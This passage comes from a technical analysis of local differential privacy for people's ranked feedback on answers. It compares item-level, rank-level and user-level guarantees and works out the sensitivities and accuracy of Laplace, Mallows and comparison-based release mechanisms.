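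The largest possible $k$ is $m-1$. To turn one ranking into another, we can leave in place the longest sequence of answers that appear in the same order in both, whether or not they are adjacent, and move each of the others once. At least one answer can always stay, so $m-1$ moves are enough. Reversing a ranking takes all $m-1$ moves, because no two answers appear in the same order in both rankings. For four answers, the steps are ABCD → BCDA → CDBA → DCBA.

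Item-level privacy with budget $\varepsilon$ therefore implies rank-level privacy with a budget of at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$. If a person ranks $N$ lists and the device adds independent noise to each, composition gives a user-level budget of at most $N(m-1)\varepsilon$. The table shows what an item-level budget of 1 guarantees.

| Guarantee | Budget with four answers | Budget with eight answers |
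|---|---|---|
| Item-level, one list | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-level, one list | 3 | 7 |
| User-level, ten lists | 30 | 70 |

A budget of 7 lets an observer's odds change by a factor of about 1,100. A budget of 70 allows a factor of about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is no protection in practice. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) already calls the guarantee "all but meaningless" at a budget of 50.

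Chen and colleagues also give a much lower figure of 10 for ten lists, but this assumes that each list changes by at most one move. The figure doesn't hold under their own definition of user-level privacy, which allows every list to change completely. For that definition, they derive the same $N(m-1)\varepsilon$.

All these conversions are upper limits, and some mechanisms stay below them. Chen and colleagues' mechanism has a rank-level privacy loss of 4 instead of 7 when it labels the top four of eight answers. Other mechanisms reach the limit, such as a device that outputs a random ranking with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon d}$, where $d$ is the number of moves from the true ranking. This device satisfies item-level privacy with budget ε, but it is $e^{7\varepsilon}$ times as likely to output a given ranking of eight answers when that ranking is the true one as when its reverse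 is.

The worst case, the exact reverse, is only one ranking out of 40,320. Kong's method of counting shows how far the others are from the rater's true ranking. The last column gives the highest confidence an observer can reach at an item-level budget of 1, after starting undecided between the true ranking and one other.

| Moves from the true ranking | Number of rankings | Largest change in odds | Highest confidence |
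|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | × 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 841 | × 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 6,105 | × 20 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 17,557 | × 55 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 14,337 | × 148 | 99.3% |
| 6 | 1,429 | × 403 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 1 | × 1,097 | 99.9% |

Almost four fifths of all rankings are four or five moves away. Against a typical alternative, then, the item-level guarantee is already weak.

A designer can also convert a target rank-level or user-level budget into an item-level one. An item-level budget of 1/7 is enough for a rank-level budget of 1, and 1/70 is enough for a user-level budget of 1 over ten lists. But at 1/70, an observer who starts undecided between two rankings one move apart can become at most 50.4% sure of either, so each list conveys almost nothing.

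### Three secrets a rater might want to keep

Suppose the eight answers run from the most restrictive to the most permissive, and an observer wants to know whether the rater ranked them in that order or in reverse. With a privacy budget of 1, item-level privacy could leave the observer 99.9% sure, while rank-level privacy would leave the observer at most 73.1% sure.

Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) give another way to interpret these budgets in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. If a test wrongly classes 5% of permissive raters as restrictive, it can correctly identify at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ × 5% of the restrictive ones, which is about 13.6% at a budget of 1. At a budget of 3 this limit reaches 100%, and they describe this form of the guarantee as almost vacuous. Under item-level privacy, reversing a list of four answers is enough to reach that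 point, so a rater who wants to hide which of two opposite orders she holds needs rank-level privacy.

Item-level privacy is better suited to hiding where a rater placed a single revealing answer. Suppose one of the eight answers repeats a political party's slogan, and the rater wants to hide its position. For an observer who already knows her order for the other seven, eight rankings are possible, all one move apart. If the observer initially gives each position a 12.5% chance, the output can raise the chance of any one position to at most 28%.

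An observer who knows less about the other seven answers can sometimes learn more about the slogan. Suppose the observer knows only that the party's supporters rank the whole list one way and its opponents rank it the opposite way. The slogan is first in one ranking and last in the other, but the other answers change places too. The two rankings are seven moves apart, and the order of the other answers in the output can reveal the slogan's position. Chen and colleagues say that an adversary cannot infer the exact position of any individual item, but the factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ applies to the position alone only if, in the observer's beliefs, that position is independent of the order of the other answers. Rank-level privacy does not require this independence.

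The rater's secret may also show only across many prompts. Suppose ten prompts each have one religious and one secular answer, and for each list the device sends a single randomised bit reporting which of the two she ranked higher. Under rank-level privacy with a budget of 1 per list, each bit is correct 73.1% of the time. If she always prefers the religious answer, an observer who follows the majority of the ten bits, and tosses a coin for ties, identifies her preference about 93% of the time. Only user-level privacy, which applies one budget to all ten lists together, protects this secret. With a total budget of 1, each list gets 0.1, and the same observer is right about 56% of the time.

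A user-level guarantee depends on knowing which lists come from the same person. A company can match a paid contractor's lists through payroll, but a member of the public may have several accounts. Amin and colleagues point out that people who frequently change their identifiers tend to care most about privacy, and a system that treats each identifier as a separate person gives them the weakest protection.

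Even user-level privacy doesn't prevent inferences from other people's data. Meehan and colleagues give the example of a survey about a contagious disease, in which an observer pools the noisy answers from one household to work out whether a particular member is infected. Similarly, if the members of a rater's congregation hold similar views, an observer could combine their noisy rankings to infer the rater's views.

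### Whether item-level privacy is enough

*Element Level Differential Privacy* (Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht, 2019) suggests a weaker guarantee because user-level privacy is demanding and may hide more than people need. In a study of the words people use in email, for example, user-level privacy must hide the difference between somebody who sends hundreds of emails a day and somebody who has never typed a word. A user may care only about hiding whether she has ever used a particular word. The paper therefore defines a distance between inputs and treats those at distance 1 or less as neighbours. Composition, post-processing and group privacy still hold under this definition.

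Item-level privacy for rankings follows the same pattern, with the number of moves as the distance. One move can take an answer from the top of the list to the bottom, which makes this guarantee stronger than one that counts swaps of adjacent answers. In a list of eight, that move would take seven adjacent swaps, and a full reversal would take 28.

Chen and colleagues argue that item-level privacy protects against the main risk of leakage from ranked feedback while preserving enough signal for training. They leave mechanisms optimised for the stricter guarantees to future work, because extending their approach directly would use a large privacy budget.

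Facebook's release of data on the web links its users had shared offers some support for such a compromise. The privacy guarantee covered each action instead of each user, but Kifer and colleagues report that the budget was small enough to give 99% of users protection similar to a user-level guarantee. They call this approach a "principled compromise" and say that, when user-level privacy isn't feasible, it is better than suppressing the data or using a less rigorous method. However, they warn that an observer may learn the general trend of a user's behaviour, and they urge organisations to keep working towards user-level guarantees.

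With rankings, the designer knows the worst case in advance, because any ranking of eight answers can be turned into any other in at most seven moves. This is an advantage over records of online activity, where a user can take any number of actions and the designer has to estimate privately how many most people take. But choosing a privacy budget small enough for the worst case in rankings, such as 1/7, can lose the noise reduction that made item-level privacy attractive.

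The main objection to item-level privacy is that raters may need to hide the pattern of the whole ranking. Amin and colleagues argue more generally that relaxing the neighbour relation does not change the consequences of a disclosure, even if the result is still called differential privacy. If a rater could lose her job for supporting assisted dying, hiding whether she put palliative care second or fifth does little to protect her. Raters who disagree most also tend to have rankings that are many moves apart, so item-level privacy is weakest on the most divisive questions. Chen and colleagues motivate their work by the risk that preferences reveal a person's values and beliefs, but that risk comes more from the whole pattern than from one position. They offer no evidence that the position of a single answer is usually what raters want to hide.

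The right guarantee therefore depends on the prompts and on how many lists each person ranks. For eight summaries of a football report, item-level privacy may be enough, because even the full ranking reveals little about the person. For answers to a contested moral question, rank-level privacy is a more sensible minimum. A contractor who ranks such answers every day also needs a user-level limit.

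The choice between item-level and rank-level privacy also affects comparisons between lists and pairs. With two answers, $m-1$ is 1, so the two kinds of privacy are the same. With eight, an item-level budget of 1 can allow a rank-level budget of 7. An experiment that gives both a pair and a list an item-level budget of 1 may give the list an advantage by protecting it less. To test whether a private list is more useful than a private pair, researchers need to give both the same rank-level guarantee.

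## Why the sensitivity of a ranking is high

The sensitivity of a ranking, which sets the amount of noise, depends on the neighbour relation. It also depends on whether the device records the ranking as eight positions, 28 comparisons, or a yes or no for each answer.

### Positions

Suppose the device records each answer's position. In the four-answer ranking ABCD, the answers A, B, C and D have positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. If A drops to the bottom, the ranking becomes BCDA and the positions become 4, 1, 2 and 3. A has moved three places and the other three answers have each moved up one, so the total absolute change is 6.

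When an answer moves $d$ places, its own position changes by $d$ and the positions of the $d$ answers it passes change by 1 each, for a total change of $2d$. In a ranking of $m$ answers, the longest possible move is $m-1$ places, so the item-level sensitivity is $2(m-1)$, or 14 for eight answers. Xu and colleagues arrive at this figure, as do Chen and colleagues.

Half of the total change of 14 comes from answers the rater has not changed her mind about. This would not happen if she had rated each answer separately from 1 to 8 instead of ranking them. Lowering one rating would leave the other seven unchanged, so the total change would be at most 7.

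Under rank-level privacy, the worst case is a complete reversal. With eight answers, the positions change by 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, which adds up to 32. Wang, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating Votes with Local Differential Privacy*, prove that no other change is larger. They study voting rules that give a fixed number of points $w_j$ to the candidate in place $j$ of each voter's ranking. Take two rankings that put some pair of candidates in the same order, and exchange those two candidates in the second ranking. The total change in points never falls. Repeating the exchange eventually produces the exact reverse of the first ranking, so the sensitivity is

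$$\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{m} |w_j - w_{m+1-j}|.$$

For positions, this equals $m^2/2$, rounded down when $m$ is odd.

The figure for a reversal is 32, much lower than the 98 that comes from multiplying the item-level figure of 14 by the seven moves a reversal takes. It is lower because only one of the seven moves has to cover the whole list, and some of the shifts cancel. Laplace noise on positions that satisfies item-level privacy with a budget of 1 therefore has a rank-level privacy loss of 32/14, or about 2.3, instead of the 7 that the general conversion allows.

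### Comparisons

The device could instead record the 28 comparisons that the ranking implies. *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (2024) uses this format, with $m(m-1)/2$ yes-or-no values for each person's ranking of $m$ items. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of these values that differ.

Moving one answer can change only the $m-1$ comparisons that include it. Dropping A from first place to last changes all seven of its comparisons, and reversing the whole ranking changes all 28. Meehan and colleagues, who use the distance to shuffle records within groups, give a formula that matches this count. If the members of a group lie at most $\omega$ places apart, rearranging them can change the distance by $\omega(\omega+1)/2$, which is 28 when $\omega$ is 7.

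These figures also apply when a mechanism scores each possible output by its Kendall tau distance from the true ranking. Replacing the true ranking with a neighbour changes that score by at most the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings.

A single comparison has sensitivity 1 under both neighbour relations, because one move can flip its result and a full reversal can change it no further. The device must pick the pair without using the ranking, or the choice could reveal information about it. *Private Rank Aggregation under Local Differential Privacy* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2019) bases its method on such comparisons. The collector asks each person about $K$ randomly chosen pairs, and the device answers each question with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon/K$.

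Rank-level privacy requires this even split if the device answers all 28 questions, since reversing the ranking changes every answer. With a total budget of 1, each answer gets 1/28, and randomised response reports the true answer 50.9% of the time. Under item-level privacy, at most seven answers can change, so each gets a budget of 1/7 and is reported truthfully 53.6% of the time.

Under item-level privacy, the device can report four comparisons with no more noise in each than if it reported only one. Suppose it divides the eight answers into four separate pairs and reports which answer the rater preferred in each. Every answer belongs to only one pair, so moving a single answer changes at most one report. The device can therefore use the full budget of 1 for each report, and each is true 73.1% of the time. But reversing the whole ranking changes all four reports, so the rank-level privacy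 loss is 4. To reduce it to 1, the device would have to give each report a budget of 0.25, and each would then be true only 56.2% of the time.

### Top-B labels

The device can also discard most of the order and record only whether each answer is among the best $B$. When one answer moves, every other answer shifts by at most one place, so at most one of them can cross the boundary. A single move therefore changes at most two labels, however long the list is. For example, if $B$ is 4 and the top answer of eight falls to last place, that answer leaves the top group and the one that was fifth enters.

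Under rank-level privacy, the entire top group can change. Reversing a list of eight swaps the top four with the bottom four, which changes all eight labels. In general, at most $B$ answers can leave the top group and at most $m-B$ can enter it, so the sensitivity is $2\min(B, m-B)$. It is smallest when the device marks only the favourite, where it is 2 under both relations.

The table summarises these results. In the first three rows, moving the first answer to last place is a worst case for item-level privacy, and reversing the whole ranking is a worst case for rank-level privacy. The last column applies to mechanisms whose privacy loss grows in proportion to the change, such as Laplace noise and randomised response on each label.

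| What the device uses | Item-level sensitivity | With m = 8 | Rank-level sensitivity | With m = 8 | Rank-level loss at an item-level budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2(m − 1) | 14 | m²/2, rounded down | 32 | 2.3 |
| Kendall tau distance, or all pairs | m − 1 | 7 | m(m − 1)/2 | 28 | 4 |
| Top-B labels, B = 4 | 2 | 2 | 2·min(B, m − B) | 8 | 4 |
| One comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

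### From sensitivity to noise

The scale of Laplace noise is the sensitivity divided by the privacy budget. At an item-level budget of 1, the noise on each position has a scale of 14 and a standard deviation of about 20, while the positions run only from 1 to 8. A noisy position falls between 1 and 8 only about a fifth of the time. If the trainer sorts the answers by their noisy positions, the true first answer ranks above the true last one 62% of the time, and two neighbouring answers keep their order 52% of the time. Rank-level privacy raises the scale to 32.

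Wang and colleagues give an example with five candidates, who receive between 0 and 4 points. The rank-level sensitivity is 12. At a budget of 1, a vote of 2, 3, 4, 1 and 0 points might leave the device as 26.6, −45.2, 6.3, −7.3 and −1.5. (The paper's introduction prints the noise scale upside down, as ε/Δ, but its algorithm correctly uses Δ/ε.)

In an election, this noise largely averages out over many voters. By the variance formula in the same paper, about 390 people would have to rank the same eight answers under item-level privacy to bring the standard deviation of the noise in an answer's average position down to one place. Rank-level privacy would take about 2,050 people. This averaging helps little when only one or two people rank the answers to each prompt, so the trainer has to pool what it learns across different prompts instead.

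### Sensitivity and the number of possible rankings

Chen and colleagues attribute the excessive noise to the high sensitivity of full rankings. The large number of possible rankings is a separate cause, and would make a ranking hard to release even if the sensitivity were low. High sensitivity limits how strongly the exponential mechanism can favour a good output, while the number of possible outputs determines how many others share the remaining probability.

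The table below shows the effect of the number of possible outputs alone. It uses the score from the earlier example of releasing a favourite, which is 1 for the truth and 0 for everything else. The sensitivity of this score is 1 for every kind of release in the table, under both neighbour relations, because a single move can change which output is true. The chances in the table are for a budget of 1.

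| What the device releases | Possible outputs | Chance of releasing the exact truth |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 2 | 73.1% |
| The favourite of eight | 8 | 28% |
| The top four of eight, as a group | 70 | 3.8% |
| The full ranking of eight | 40,320 | 1 in 14,800 |

Under rank-level privacy, no mechanism can output the true ranking more often than this on average. If a mechanism outputs a ranking with some probability when that ranking is true, it must output the same ranking with at least $1/e$ of that probability when any other ranking is true. For each true ranking, the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1.

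High sensitivity does little harm, however, when there are few outputs. Suppose the device can release only one of two rankings, from the most restrictive answer to the most permissive or the reverse. It scores each ranking by the number of pairs it orders as the rater did. The rank-level sensitivity of this score is 28, yet if the rater's ranking is one of the two, the device reports it 73.1% of the time at a budget of 1. The large sensitivity does no harm here because the right output also scores 28 points higher than the wrong one.

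Scoring a full ranking by exact match keeps the sensitivity at 1 but gives no credit for near misses, so an output with two neighbouring answers swapped is no likelier than a complete reversal. Scoring by Kendall tau distance gives credit for near misses but raises the sensitivity. With this scoring and a privacy budget of 1, each additional correctly ordered pair makes an output about 15% likelier under item-level privacy and about 4% likelier under rank-level privacy. However, outputs with many pairs in the wrong order vastly outnumber those with few.

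High sensitivity and the large number of possible rankings also need different remedies. Narrowing the neighbour relation from rank-level to item-level lowers the sensitivity of many scores but leaves the number of rankings at 40,320. Releasing the top four as an unordered set reduces the number of possible outputs to 70 under either relation.

### Checking the published comparison

Chen and colleagues compare three ways of releasing listwise feedback on $m$ answers. They give a sensitivity of $m^2$ for a vector of scores, $2(m-1)$ for a vector of ranks and 2 for binary labels, or 64, 14 and 2 for eight answers. They conclude that more detailed feedback needs more noise for the same level of privacy, and the comparison is part of their case for releasing only top-B labels.

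The figures for ranks and labels are correct for item-level privacy, but the figure for scores assumes a much larger change. Its derivation scales the scores to run from 0 to $m$, then lets every score fall from $m$ to 0 at once. With eight answers, that is eight changes of 8 points each. All the answers are tied both before and after the change, so the change is no reason to rank them differently.

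The calculation behind the figure holds if two score vectors count as neighbours whenever the rankings they produce are neighbours. Under that definition, the guarantee has to hide everything about the scores that the ranking leaves out, such as whether the rater is generous or harsh, which is a far stronger requirement than hiding the position of one answer. The next table separates the two cases.

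| Release, with m = 8 and B = 4 | Published sensitivity | One score changes or one answer moves | All scores or the whole ranking can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Ranks | 14 | 14 | 32 |
| Top-B labels | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If only one score can change, scores are less sensitive than ranks, because changing one score does not displace the others. Protecting one score is not quite the same as item-level privacy for rankings, since two raters whose rankings differ by one move may have given different scores to every answer. If everything can change, the published order of the three rows is correct, but the gaps are smaller. Scores are then twice as sensitive as ranks instead of nearly five times, and ranks are four times as sensitive as labels instead of seven.

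The rows also use different units. The sensitivity of 14 applies to ranks that span seven places, and the sensitivity of 2 applies to labels that span one unit. In both cases, the item-level sensitivity is twice the span. This holds for any points system that gives more to higher places, because an answer that falls from top to bottom loses the full span and the answers that move up gain the same amount in total. Item-level Laplace noise is therefore the same size relative to the span for labels and ranks.

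Labels still have an advantage at item level, because every answer in the top group differs from every answer outside it by the full range of the label. Averaged over all 28 pairs, two answers differ by 3 places in the ranks and by 0.57 in the top-four labels. Dividing these differences by the noise scale at a budget of 1 gives 0.21 for ranks and 0.29 for labels. The labels' advantage is about a third, much smaller than the sevenfold difference in sensitivity. Under rank-level privacy, ranks do better, at 0.09 compared with 0.07 for labels. Marking only the favourite gives 0.13 at either level, so by this measure it is the best of the three under rank-level privacy, the stricter guarantee.

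Chen and colleagues describe the Laplace scales as "conservative upper bounds" and say that mechanisms designed for rankings or labels may need less noise. For a single comparison at a budget of 1, the formulas of Yan and colleagues show that randomised response gives the true answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for adding Laplace noise to a 0 or 1 and then rounding. For full rankings, Xu and colleagues prove that drawing from a Mallows model preserves the order of more pairs on average than adding Laplace noise to the ranks, at the same item-level budget. The mechanism proposed by Chen and colleagues also avoids Laplace noise, and its accuracy depends on the sensitivity of its own score.

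## Ways to release a whole noisy ranking

A device can add noise to a complete ranking of eight answers in several ways, and some preserve much more of the order than others. One way to compare them is by the share of the 28 pairs of answers that the released ranking puts in the same order as the rater did. A random ranking gets 50% of the pairs right on average. The figures below are for a privacy budget of 1, under both item-level and rank-level privacy.

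### Randomised response over all orderings

The most direct method treats the 40,320 possible orderings of eight items as the possible answers to a single question. It gives the true ordering a weight of $e$ and every other ordering a weight of 1. The weights total about 40,321.7, so the device releases the true ordering with probability 2.718/40,321.7, or about 0.00007.

We can find the expected share of correct pairs by splitting the true ordering's weight into 1 and 1.718. If every ordering had a weight of 1, the draw would be completely random. With the extra 1.718, the device in effect sends the true ordering with probability 1.718/40,321.7, or 0.0043%, and a completely random ordering the rest of the time. A random ordering gets half the pairs right on average, so the expected share is 50% plus half of 0.0043%, or 50.002%.

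The method fails because the number of possible orderings grows so fast with the number of answers. At the same privacy budget, it orders 73.1% of pairs correctly with two answers, 61.1% with three and 53.3% with four. Getting a list of eight exactly right half the time would require a budget of about 10.6.

Item-level privacy doesn't help randomised response, which gives every wrong ordering the same probability, however close it is to the true one. The true ordering is already $e$ times as likely as any other, the largest ratio that either guarantee allows between neighbours.

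### Laplace noise on the positions

The device can instead add independent Laplace noise to each answer's position, from 1 to 8, and sort the answers by the results. Sorting is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The noise has a scale of 14 under item-level privacy and 32 under rank-level privacy.

Whether two answers keep their order depends on how far apart they were. Let $x$ be the gap between their true positions divided by the noise scale. In a proof, Xu and colleagues use the known distribution of the difference between two Laplace variables to show that the pair keeps its order with probability

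$$1 - e^{-x}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{x}{4}\right).$$

Under item-level privacy, $x$ runs from 1/14 for neighbouring answers to 7/14 for the first and last, which gives the 52% and 62% mentioned earlier. A list of eight has seven pairs one place apart, six pairs two places apart, and so on down to a single pair seven places apart. The average over all 28 pairs is 55.3%. With a noise scale of 32, the average is 52.3%.

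### The Mallows mechanism

The exponential mechanism does give credit for near misses if it scores each ranking by its Kendall tau distance from the true one. The result is a Mallows model centred on the true ranking. The device releases ranking $o$ when the truth is $\phi$ with probability

$$Q(o\mid\phi)=\frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\phi,o)}}{Z},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\theta$ is called the dispersion, although a larger $\theta$ keeps the output closer to the truth.

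Whatever the true ranking is, one ranking has no pairs wrong, seven have one pair wrong, 27 have two wrong, and so on, so $Z$ is the same for every true ranking. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent fact for their own mechanism by a similar counting argument. Because $Z$ is constant, the exponential mechanism can leave out its usual factor of 2 here, and $\theta$ is the budget divided by the sensitivity. Meehan and colleagues set the dispersion in the same way for their shuffling method.

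The sensitivity of the distance is 7 under item-level privacy and 28 under rank-level privacy, so the dispersion $\theta$ is 1/7 or 1/28. With $\theta = 1/7$, the device releases the true ranking about once in 6,400 times, and is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to release the true ranking as its reverse. With $\theta = 1/28$, the device releases the true ranking once in 24,700 times, less often than randomised response does, but still gets more pairs right because its wrong rankings are more often close to the true one.

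### Sampling by insertion

A device doesn't need to list all 40,320 rankings to draw one from the Mallows model. Xu and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the noisy ranking one answer at a time:

1. Start a new list with the rater's true favourite.
2. Take her second choice and place it either above or below the favourite.
3. Take each remaining answer in her true order and insert it somewhere in the new list. When the $t$-th answer arrives, there are $t$ possible places.
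4. Choose the place at random, giving weight $e^{\varepsilon k/(m-1)}$ to the place with $k$ answers above it.

Every answer already on the list truly ranks above the new one, so $k$ is the number of pairs that the insertion orders correctly. The bottom place is always the correct and most likely one.

With eight answers and a budget of 1, each place in the list has $e^{1/7}$, or 1.154, times the weight of the place above it. The second answer goes below the favourite with probability 1.154/2.154, or 53.6%. The eighth answer has eight possible places, with weights that run from 1 at the top to 2.718 at the bottom and add up to 13.91. It goes to the bottom with probability 19.5% and to the top with probability 7.2%, compared with 12.5% for each if the place were chosen uniformly at random.

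Each final ranking comes from exactly one sequence of insertions, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the seven choices. The exponents in that product add up to 1/7 times the number of correct pairs, and the total weight at each step depends only on how many answers have arrived, so the procedure samples the Mallows model. Moving one answer in the true ranking changes the number of correct pairs by at most seven, so it changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e$.

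Anyone implementing this should use the exponent from the algorithm. Two lemmas in the paper's main text multiply a count of correct pairs by $\varepsilon m/2$, which would be 4 here and, read literally, would raise the item-level privacy loss from 1 to at least 28. The proofs divide the count by the number of ordered pairs, $m(m-1)$, which brings the exponent back to $\varepsilon/(m-1)$ per pair. Xu and colleagues also tested the algorithm's privacy by running it ten million times on a ranking and on each of its neighbours, for lists of three to five answers. The largest change in output frequencies matched the intended budget.

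### Mallows compared with Laplace

The proof by Xu and colleagues that the Mallows mechanism beats Laplace noise under item-level privacy covers any list length and any budget. They compare the two methods one answer at a time, counting how many of the answers that truly rank above the $t$-th answer stay above it. With insertion, the expected number is

$$(t-1)+\frac{t}{q^t-1}-\frac{1}{q-1}, \qquad q=e^{\varepsilon/(m-1)}.$$

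With Laplace noise, the expected number of originally higher-ranked answers that an answer stays below is the sum of the pair probabilities given earlier. Insertion gives a larger expected number for every answer after the first. In the running example, the last answer stays below an average of 4.23 of the other seven with insertion and 3.99 with Laplace noise. Over the whole list, the Mallows mechanism gets an average of 16.3 of the 28 pairs right, and Laplace noise gets 15.5.

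The next table shows the chance, in percent, that a pair keeps its order under each mechanism.

| Places apart | Pairs | Laplace, item-level | Mallows, item-level | Laplace, rank-level | Mallows, rank-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 55.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 57.1 | 60.6 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
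| 6 | 2 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| 7 | 1 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 55.4 | 54.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 52.3 | 52.1 |

Under rank-level privacy, Laplace noise does slightly better, so the theorem doesn't carry over to the stricter guarantee. Going from one move to a full reversal multiplies the sensitivity of the Kendall tau distance by 4 but that of the positions by only 2.3, so the Mallows mechanism has to increase its noise by a larger factor. Its lead under item-level privacy also depends on leaving out the factor of 2 in the exponential mechanism. With that factor, it would get 54.2% of pairs right, which is less than Laplace noise gets.

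In a simulation, Xu and colleagues drew 20,000 noisy rankings with each method at privacy budgets from 0.1 to 30. The Mallows mechanism kept more pairs of items in their original order in every case, and its advantage grew with the length of the list. They then trained models to predict rankings from features of the users and items. The models trained on Mallows rankings were significantly more accurate in every setting tested, with 200 to 350 simulated users, lists of 15 or 30 items, and budgets from 1 to 4.

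They found the same on real data, a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They trained on 3,000 people's noisy rankings and tested on the other 2,000, with privacy budgets from 0.06 to 0.5. But they kept only the five kinds whose positions varied least between people, which makes the common order easier to recover from noisy data. All these comparisons used item-level privacy.

### Two risks with Mallows rankings

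The noise protects a ranking only if the device draws it once. Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who requests many noisy copies of the same ranking and looks for the ranking that best explains them. With lists of three to five items and budgets of 1 to 4 per copy, the attacker's guess converged on the true ranking as the number of copies rose to 100, which is consistent with composition. They show that the budget per copy would have to shrink in proportion to $(m-1)/\sqrt{N}$ to keep the attacker uncertain after $N$ copies. A device can avoid this by storing its first noisy ranking and sending it in response to every request.

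The other risk is to the trainer, because the noise can reverse a majority preference. Xu and colleagues state that if most raters put A above B, most noisy rankings will too, but their proof assumes that the noise flips the pair equally often for raters on both sides. This is not true when one side places the two answers further apart. Suppose 60% of raters put A first and B second, while 40% put B first and A last. At an item-level budget of 1, A stays above B in 53.6% of the first group's noisy rankings, and B stays above A in 67.2% of the second group's. Overall, only 45.3% of the noisy rankings put A above B. Xu and colleagues' result that noisy rankings leave the best possible ranking function unchanged relies on the same assumption.

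Randomised response on a single comparison can't reverse a majority on average, because it flips every rater's answer at the same known rate. With item-level Mallows rankings, the flip rate for a pair ranges from 32.8% to 46.4%, depending on how far apart the two items are in the true ranking, which the trainer can't see. Correcting for this variation would require a model of the whole ranking.

### Splitting the budget over all 28 pairs

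The device can also send a noisy answer to each of the 28 comparisons. As calculated earlier, each report is correct 50.9% of the time under rank-level privacy, with a budget of 1/28, and 53.6% under item-level privacy, with a budget of 1/7. Comparisons between neighbouring answers are as accurate as in the Mallows mechanism, but those between answers further apart are less accurate, because the noise is the same whether the two answers were one place apart or seven.

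The 28 reports usually don't form a ranking. For any three answers, there is a 25% chance that the reports form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A list of eight answers contains 56 such triples, so about 14 will form cycles. At the rank-level budget, the reports are free of cycles only about once in 6,600 attempts.

A trainer can turn the noisy comparisons into a ranking by counting how many each answer wins. Under rank-level privacy, doing this with ties broken at random raises the share of correct pairs from 50.9% to 51.1%.

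The device can get more pairs right by discarding any set of reports that contains a cycle and redrawing all 28 until they form a ranking. The probability of sending a particular ranking with $d$ wrong pairs is then proportional to $p^{28-d}(1-p)^d$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct report. Since $p/(1-p)$ equals $e^{1/28}$, this is the Mallows model with a dispersion of 1/28, and the share of correct pairs rises to 52.1%. Redrawing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the chance of a cycle is the same for every true ranking and the device sends only the final set.

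### Releasing one comparison

The device can instead choose one of the 28 pairs at random, without looking at the ranking, and use the whole budget on it. Its report on that pair is correct 73.1% of the time under either guarantee, and it sends nothing about the other 27. If the trainer tosses a coin for those, the average accuracy over all 28 pairs is 50.8%, slightly below the 50.9% from splitting the budget.

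That average understates the value of the single report, because the trainer knows which pair the report describes. By Wu and colleagues' formula for randomised comparisons, one report at a privacy budget of 1 is worth 0.214 of a clean comparison. If the same budget is split evenly across 28 reports, they are worth 0.009 in total, about 24 times less.

The trainer can also guess the other 27 pairs better than chance, because an answer that beats one rival probably ranks above others too. For example, the trainer can put the reported winner first, the reported loser last and the other six answers between them in random order. Twelve of the 27 pairs include the winner or the loser. On average, eight of those 12 are correct if the report is true, and four if it is false. At 73.1% accuracy, the average is 6.9. Adding the reported pair, which is correct 73.1% of the time, and half of the other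 15 pairs gives an average of 15.2 correct pairs out of 28, or 54.1%.

Under rank-level privacy, a ranking guessed from one noisy comparison is closer to the truth on average than a Laplace or Mallows ranking. The Laplace and Mallows methods use their privacy budget to convey the whole order, but the noise removes so much of that information that a single privatized comparison is more useful.

Under item-level privacy, the Mallows ranking gets 58.2% of pairs right, more than the single comparison. The device can do better by reporting four separate pairs, each at the full budget, as described earlier. If the trainer ranks the four reported winners above the four reported losers, in random order within each group, 59.9% of pairs are right. Both methods have a privacy loss of 4 under the stricter rank-level guarantee, so the four comparisons don't gain accuracy by weakening it.

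| What the trainer receives or builds | Pairs right, item-level | Pairs right, rank-level |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response over all orderings | 50.002% | 50.002% |
| Laplace noise on positions, then sorting | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| Mallows ranking | 58.2% | 52.1% |
| All 28 comparisons, with the budget split | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| One comparison, coin tosses for the rest | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| One comparison, winner first and loser last | 54.1% | 54.1% |
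| Four separate comparisons, winners above losers | 59.9% | 52.7% |

### Combining comparisons from many people

Yan and colleagues tested this kind of release on the problem of finding one ranking that best represents a group. In their protocol, LDP-KwikSort, each person's device answers $K$ randomly chosen comparisons by randomised response. It splits the privacy budget evenly among the answers, so the total budget limits the privacy loss for the whole ranking.

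The collector counts the noisy answers for every pair and corrects the counts for the known flip rate. It then sorts the alternatives with KwikSort, which picks one at random as a pivot, puts each of the others above or below it according to the majority, and repeats this within each part. The correction doesn't affect the final ranking, because KwikSort uses only the direction of each majority and the correction changes only its size.

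Asking each person more questions gives the collector more answers, but each answer is noisier. Yan and colleagues derive from an error bound that the best number of questions is about $\varepsilon/2$. They use an approximation for the flip rate, but the exact formula gives almost the same number, $0.46\varepsilon$. Each question should therefore get a budget of about 2, and a person with a total budget of 1 should answer only one question. A second question would lower the total value of that person's answers from 0.214 of a clean comparison to 0.120.

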